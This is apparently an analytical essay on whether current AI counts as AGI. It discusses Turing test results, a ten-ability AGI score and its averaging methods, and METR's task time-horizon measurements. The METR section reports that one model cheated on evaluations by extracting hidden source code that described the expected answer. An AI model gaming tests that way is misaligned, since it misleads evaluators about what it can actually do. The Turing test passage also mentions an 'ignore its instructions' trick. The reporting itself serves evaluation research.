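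The researchers gave some models only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and kept most replies under five words. They delayed each message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

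| System | Instructions | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

Random guessing would give each machine 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people they were comparing it with. This was a big advance in a short time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version of the test, in which each interrogator spoke to only one witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time.

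But the conversations were short and mostly casual. Half of the games lasted no more than eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were more accurate when they said something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. Ignorance was also a good sign that a witness was human, and GPT-4.5's assigned persona did not have "expansive world knowledge". The model therefore passed partly by hiding abilities that most people lack. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not measure intelligence directly.

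For the same reason, the result can't settle whether a system is below human level on average. A five-minute chat doesn't show whether someone could run a project or do a tax return. The 73% figure supports the claim that GPT-4.5 could hold an adequate conversation, but the *Nature* argument depends on the expert tier for any stronger claim.

### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

The published replies to the *Nature* comment mostly attack its reliance on behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded their short response in *Nature* into *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that Chen and colleagues weaken this to success on tests. Developers can train models on the tests themselves or on similar material, and performance may then fall when conditions change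 only slightly. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related point that higher benchmark scores can't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence if the benchmarks don't test all of them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one study, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed on the final rating. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This is strong evidence of a difference in behaviour, which a test could include. Being unable to tell when to be unsure is a weakness in one ability, so it counts against a system's level of intelligence but doesn't show that its intelligence isn't general.

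Their treatment of mathematics has become outdated faster. They discounted AI's solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure rather than hard. The Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues describe is much harder to dismiss for those reasons.

In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as two black boxes. He argues that we explain what people do by calling them intelligent because we don't fully understand how their minds work. We do know how LLMs work, he says, because engineers built them to predict text, and that mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. But this would make human intelligence depend on our not understanding the mind, and people would not stop being intelligent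 if neuroscientists one day explained every human thought in terms of neurons. Leon Bergen also disputes how much anyone knows about LLMs. He told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without knowing why their methods worked.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better argument, which he posted at Daily Nous and Leiter Reports. A large enough look-up table could give a suitable reply to every possible message, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Suitable replies are therefore not enough to make a system intelligent, and it is reasonable to consider how the system produces them. Salvaggio adds that developers optimise LLMs to produce text that looks thoughtful, so treating such text as proof of thought is circular.

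Maudlin's table shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour. It gives less reason to doubt that an actual LLM is intelligent, because an LLM is far too small to store a reply to every possible message and must answer new questions some other way. The table also matters little to "below-human AGI", because Mukobi defines each phase by what systems can do. Someone who thinks LLMs have no intelligence can still ask whether they perform below people on average. Chen and his colleagues do not seem to have published an answer to any of these replies.

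### What almost everyone can do

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd accepts most of what the *Nature* comment says about breadth. Writing in 2026, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, he calls AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI". Most prominent definitions require human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, and he lists several tasks at which the models were worse than almost all humans. They struggled to manage anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and often failed at simple web navigation. They could be scammed when running a vending machine. They couldn't learn from experience beyond roughly a week's worth of context, and they were poor at knowing how confident to be. They were also worse than children at Pokémon, which is a long game but much tidier than most office jobs.

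This exposes a gap in the argument from fair comparison. Chen and colleagues argue well that it would be unfair to require an AGI to match every expert, since no individual has mastered both number theory and physics. Their argument is much weaker against the requirement that an AGI do what almost everyone can, such as deal with a contractor over several weeks.

The best defence is that people can also lack very common abilities. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compared LLMs to patients with neurological conditions, who may be unable to recall earlier conversations or may be blind without realising it. He didn't think such deficits meant that a person lacked general intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that one missing ability rules out general intelligence. It is weaker support for the claim that the system is at human level, because a system that couldn't remember last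 month's meetings still couldn't do a job that required it.

Fairness can also be used to argue against the claim that AGI is already here. A commenter at Leiter Reports pointed out that LLMs have far more memory, data and energy than any person, and suggested either comparing them with a human who has the same resources or limiting the machine to a human's energy and space. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a reasonable way to compare efficiency, but it is less useful for deciding what a system can do, because a system that needs more resources than a person may still be able to do the same task.

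Some people reply to Todd that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs a better harness. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and adds that if AGI requires a good enough harness and nobody has built one, then AGI doesn't exist yet. His list of gaps dates from early 2026.

Todd also objects that if people hear AGI is already here while the economy is growing at its usual rate, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. He expects a system that can do almost everything people do to be more like a new workforce than a tool, and perhaps to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have the opposite worry, that denying that AGI is here lets people put off asking who benefits from it and who is harmed. Both arguments depend on how the public reacts to the word, but neither comes with evidence about that. Todd would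 prefer more precise terms, such as AI that can automate coding or AI research.

### How much data is too much?

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, denies that LLMs are even general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better.

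The same concern led Chollet to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The chess comparison from Chen and colleagues doesn't answer it. The two masters play equally well today, but if they started with the same advantages, most people would expect the one who needed only one year to learn the next game faster. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, added that the gap between a child and an LLM is far greater than ten to one, and suspected that the child recognises patterns while the LLM relies on sheer volume.

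Training an LLM takes an enormous amount of text, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stressed that the finished model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. It often learns quickly this way, although it may lose what it learned once the context runs out. Bach's objection is strong against the claim that LLMs learn as people do. But it is too demanding as a test of generality, because Bach describes a system that learns and reasons better than people after less reading. No human meets that standard, and Chen and colleagues warn against such demands.

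### "General" and "human-level" are different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating these two claims. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", while the headline question is about "human-level intelligence". The post argues that human intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so the answer to the headline is partly yes and partly no.

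Musser treats generality and ability as separate dimensions, as Google DeepMind's scale does: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but could barely put a sentence together. In the same article, Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived once models had language. The writer Robin Sloan made a similar claim in January 2026, writing that the key word in AGI is "General" and that "generality has been achieved" (quoted in Willison 2026). Sloan contrasts language models with systems such as AlphaGo, which developers trained for one purpose. Neither claim requires a model to match a person at any particular task.

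"Below-human AGI" combines a yes to generality with a no to human level:

| Source | Are the systems general? | Are they at human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | They claim competence, with many flaws |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by the standards we apply to individuals |
| Mukobi, on the systems of 2024 | Yes | No, on average |
| Todd | Yes, impressively so | No, because they lack abilities that almost everyone has |
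| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | No | No |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could have accepted Mukobi's label for the chatbots of 2023 without giving up any claim in their essay. Todd and Mukobi describe similar systems and disagree mainly about whether to call them AGI. The qualifier "below-human" would partly address Todd's worry, since it implies that a human-level stage is still to come.

Chen and colleagues' position is harder to classify. Their basic argument is compatible with the label, because a person who scores well below average on most tests still has general intelligence, and a machine could too. But their expert tier conflicts with it. Very few people can win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or solve PhD-level problems in several fields. If a system performs at that level on enough of the tasks that count, its average will be above the human average, even if it still fails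 at practical tasks such as getting a bathroom decorated.

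## Scoring models on ten human abilities

Leading models win olympiad medals but fail at things almost everyone can do, so any claim about their average ability depends on how one combines these results. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* proposed a way to combine them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the work, and his 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marcus, who had dismissed the claim that AGI was already here. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both range of abilities and skill. On their scale of 0% to 100%, only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

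### Ten abilities from human psychology

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on another, for example, both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

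Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted ten broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They left out touch and physical skills.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
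| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what other people believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound, images and video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
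| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the test items are simple for people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the person or model sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 earned no points on this test. To check whether a model makes things up, an examiner might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened.

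GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and 13 come from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 did not improve on speed or on either kind of long-term memory.

Some of the zeros behind these totals make models look weaker than they are, because many points are all-or-nothing. For example, a model earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks. GPT-5 earned neither point, but it scored 70.8% on part of one of those benchmarks, SPACE, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). GPT-4o had scored 43.8% a year earlier, and people average 88.9%. A model earns four points for not making things up only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of very specific factual questions. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. A model that cut the rate to 6%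 would also earn none of the four points, even though it would be far more trustworthy than GPT-5.

### The missing memory

The score of zero for storing long-term memories is accurate, because using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. During a conversation, the model can refer to anything in its context window, the material it can take in at once, but it carries none of this into the next conversation.

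The memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* are designed to detect this. An examiner gives the model some information and asks about it in a new session, typically after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, with external tools switched off. The information might be a 3,000-word story with several interlocking plots, a phone number, the news that a user has changed jobs, or a procedure for cleaning up a certain kind of data. Many people would fail some of these tests, such as reproducing a short mathematical proof two days after seeing it, but nearly everyone can remember how a story ended.

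Users may not notice the gap, because models can work around it in ways the paper calls "capability contortions". One is to put everything the model might need, such as all the code for a program, into a very long context window. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Another is web search, which makes up for unreliable recall of facts such as the date of a treaty, but can't find what a colleague explained last Tuesday. Developers can also connect a model to private documents, but the model is then looking things up rather than learning them.

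People also rely on diaries and search engines, so it isn't obvious that a workaround should count against a machine. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its tools, so they might give some credit for memory to a harness that saves notes and feeds them back in the next day. That would be right for Mukobi's human-level phase, which depends on useful work, if the notes are good enough. But notes are a poor substitute for practice, because a new employee who has dealt with fifty complaints is usually better at the fifty-first in ways that would be hard to write down.

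### One profile, four averages

GPT-5's scores, as percentages of the marks available for each ability and in ascending order, are 0, 30, 40, 40, 40, 60, 70, 90, 100 and 100. There are several reasonable ways to summarise them:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | The sum, 570, divided by 10 | 57% |
| Median | Halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, 40 and 60 | 50% |
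| Geometric mean | The tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together | 0% |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 0% |

The geometric mean is 0% because it is calculated by multiplying the ten scores together, and the score for long-term memory storage is 0%. The geometric mean of the other nine scores is 58%. If a developer raised the memory score to 30% and changed nothing else, the geometric mean of all ten would rise from 0% to 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%.

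The right choice depends on how tasks combine the abilities. If someone asks a chatbot separate questions that each rely mainly on one ability, they can use the model where it is strong and do the rest themselves, so the arithmetic mean is a fair guide. If a job needs all ten abilities at once, the weakest one limits performance, so the minimum is a better guide. Most jobs are somewhere in between. Mukobi's phrase "below human level on average" is ambiguous about which average to use. This question rarely comes up when people compare each other, because those who are good at one mental ability tend to be good at the rest, and a gap as large as mastering calculus but being unable to form new memories would be a sign of a neurological disorder.

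A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, so 57% does not mean "57% as good as the average person". *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes this mastery from merely having a college degree. Full marks for mathematics require multivariable calculus. Full marks for induction, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning, require reaching the 90th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, where the median person would get half marks.

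An ordinary adult would therefore score below 100% too, but the paper gives totals only for the two models, so nobody knows how far below. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A typical adult would very likely beat GPT-5 easily on memory, sight and hearing, but would probably lose on mathematics. The adult's total is likely to be higher than 57%, though that is a guess. The score does show that GPT-5 fell well short of a highly proficient adult.

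### Penalising weak spots

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) rejects the arithmetic mean. The paper argues that general intelligence needs at least adequate ability in every area because the abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires a way to store what is learned.

Fourati's replacement uses the generalised mean. For scores s₁ to s₁₀ and a chosen number p, it is

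M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati's starting figure of 58% for GPT-5 is a point above the current one.

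The principle is sound, but the number 24% deserves little weight. A score of zero would make the mean zero across half of the range, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with one-millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 1%, still a terrible score, gives about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%, but this is weak confirmation because the two scales have nothing in common except the use of percentages.

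Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors say much the same about their own total score, which they provide for convenience. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

### Weights, human tests and the ceiling

The equal weighting of the ten abilities is the easiest part of the scheme to criticize. On-the-spot reasoning predicts a person's performance on other mental tests, but this may not hold for AI, so the authors gave no ability more weight than another. They acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. As Aguilera Briones notes, psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of any argument about AI, but the same is not true of the choice of weights.

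The choice of weights greatly affects GPT-5's score because its abilities are so uneven. It averages 97% on the three abilities closest to schoolwork (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) and 40% on the other seven. It would score 68% if those three made up half the total, and 47% if they counted as a single ability. Neither weighting is absurd. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor abilities, some of which Hendrycks and his co-authors exclude.

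Raven's matrices are meant to test reasoning, but they seem to measure something different in models than in people. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures, which puts them ahead of most people. The picture version therefore largely tests a model's visual perception. Another tester found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles after he enlarged them without changing their logic, though the larger size would hardly trouble a person.

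Speed raises a similar difficulty. A model's reaction time depends partly on the chips and the network connection, so better hardware could raise its AGI score. Burnell and colleagues left speed off their own list of ten faculties for this reason. The points for hearing raise a different problem, since a deaf person would lose most of them and nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

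The scale also stops at 10 points for each ability. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems would score no higher there. Programming isn't one of the ten abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index of model capabilities that isn't capped at human level. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162. The ten-ability score might reflect very little of that progress.

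Because each ability is capped at 10 points, superhuman strength in one can't make up for a gap in another, and a system with any gap must score below 100%. If a model could instead earn 25 points for vastly superhuman ability, and GPT-5 deserved this for knowledge, writing and mathematics, its total would be 103. Nobody knows how to set such a bonus, and the cap is reasonable for the paper's aim of checking whether a system has each of the abilities that people have. But the capped score can't establish whether a model is below human level on an average that counts superhuman strengths in full.

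### Closing the gaps

Khoja and Hiscott asked what it would take to earn the points GPT-5 missed. (Khoja also co-wrote the paper that set out the scale.) They sorted advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

They thought ordinary work would fix nearly all of the models' weaknesses. Vision was improving quickly, and the puzzle results suggested that better vision would fix most of the remaining trouble with reasoning. A startup called Sesame AI had much better voice models than the big companies, so hearing had probably lagged because those companies gave it low priority. Anthropic's models made things up far less often than OpenAI's, so that problem looked solvable too. They were less sure about intuitive physics, because the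 best models did only slightly better than chance on a benchmark that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible.

Long-term memory was the exception and needed a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift. One possibility is to let a model keep adjusting some of its weights as it works. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Since a model with no long-term memory can't score above 90%, his forecast depends on that breakthrough.

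Thirteen months later, models still struggled with vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking time helped much less with perception than with text. This fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that the models have trouble seeing rather than reasoning. It also suggests that the remaining problem is mostly unreliability, since the models can usually answer such questions.

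Nobody appears to have published a full ten-ability score for any model released in 2026. In August the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) used the 2025 table for its machine intelligence figures. That month AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that several of the qualities they cover had not been tested directly on that model. Astra's skill at learning unfamiliar games suggests that it might now pass the card-sorting test, which is worth one point. Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, and without new tests nobody can say how many of those the models of late 2026 would earn.

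## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

A model that can't form new memories ought to have trouble with long tasks, and failure at long tasks was the first of the three shortfalls Mukobi listed in 2024. METR measures the ability to complete long tasks by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, so it describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

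### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person less than a minute, and one of these is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

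METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, researchers estimate them.

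Next, each agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's later work). Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, the researchers set a pass mark meant to represent human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. To summarise this, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

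p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so if β is 1, an agent has odds of two to one on a task half as long as its horizon and one to two on a task twice as long. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 80%, which is odds of four to one.

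An agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From an hour to a day

The original study covered models from 2019 to early 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds. From 2019 on, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The best models of March 2025 had horizons of about an hour.

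The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, did this in only 2 of 32. Its most common fault, in 16 runs, was giving up too soon.

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its task set, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The change raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. It also made progress since 2023 look faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. The table shows results on the new set. The figures for 2026 and for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

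| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

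The intervals became very wide in 2026 because there were few tasks left that the models failed. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's February 2026 progress report had already called for longer tasks. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

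Cheating made the measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure is the most sensible for judging whether a model can do a person's work, since an employer would not accept a copied answer from a contractor.

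In November METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast but getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. The rise in the table from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 17.4 hours in April 2026 implies a doubling roughly every 3.4 months. The confidence interval around the second figure alone would allow anything from 2.4 to 4.5 months.

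The increase surprised even people who work on these measurements. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, she felt that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that models would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons kept doubling every four months from the 17.4 hours of April 2026, models would reach that length in about 13 months, around May 2027.

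### What the 80% horizon implies

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. These two numbers are enough to work out the slope of its curve. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so:

(720 minutes / 70 minutes)^β = 4

β = ln 4 / ln(720/70) = 1.386 / 2.331 ≈ 0.595

With the slope known, the same formula gives an estimate for any other success rate. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to 95%, and odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 99%:

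95% horizon = 720 / 19^(1/0.595) ≈ 5 minutes

99% horizon = 720 / 99^(1/0.595) ≈ 19 seconds

The same curve gives Opus 4.6 a 33% chance of success on a 40-hour task, about a week's work.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope (β) | 95% horizon, extrapolated | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.59 | 5 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.96 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
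| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.80 | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is about half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is longer. If the estimates are right, Opus 4.6 is better for a hard problem where someone will check the result, and Gemini is better for routine work that nobody will check. But the confidence intervals for the 80% horizons, 27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 52 to 159 for Gemini, overlap too much to be sure which model's is longer.

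The last two columns are much less reliable than the others because they extend a fitted curve to where METR has little data. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they couldn't confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95%. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 had a faulty scoring program, no model could reach 99% at any length.

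There is also evidence that the curve has the wrong shape in this region. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that succeeds at 95% of two-minute tasks should therefore do almost as well on half-hour ones, and the five-minute estimate for Opus 4.6 could be several times too short or too long. The finding also changes how to interpret the earlier trend, because increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. It doesn't undermine the growth since 2025, when the best models were already past the 30-minute mark.

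The gap between the horizons also suggests that length isn't the main reason models fail. If a model had a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For recent models, the measured ratio is between a quarter and a tenth. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models, which would explain why models fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones. If so, some failures on long tasks are due to the kind of task rather than its length.

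### Tasks that need judgment

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and developers train models heavily on such tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works well for mathematics and code. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction. Good results on checkable tasks might therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can do the rest of a researcher's job.

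METR's November update covered both coding and judgment tasks and found models weaker at judgment. Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR nevertheless saw improvement on the design test. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the designs useful, unless the bar was somewhat lower than usefulness. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

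METR (2026) had also used such tests in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. In one, called Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning. METR ran these alongside a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, whose result is easy to measure. METR (2026) found that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at checkable tasks, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

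These tests show that models are weaker than specialists at some tasks, but they are poor evidence that models are below the level of the average person. Very few people could design an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use, and most adults would probably find it hard to grade a philosophical argument. Philosophers also disagree about which arguments are good, so a model's score depends on whose judgment counts as correct.

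### How much the software tasks can show

METR's time horizons mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR acknowledges that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. Across all economically valuable work, it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of many hours in programming and a few minutes in another field.

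The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained, have clear instructions and don't require dealing with other people. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than under automatic scoring, since code can pass every test and still not be something a company would use.

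Task times also depend heavily on how well a person knows the context. METR times people who are new to each task, whom it compares to new employees or freelance contractors. In a small experiment on issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to a 17-hour task, an experienced insider might finish it in about one to three and a half hours, which is still longer than the tasks that models could handle in 2024.

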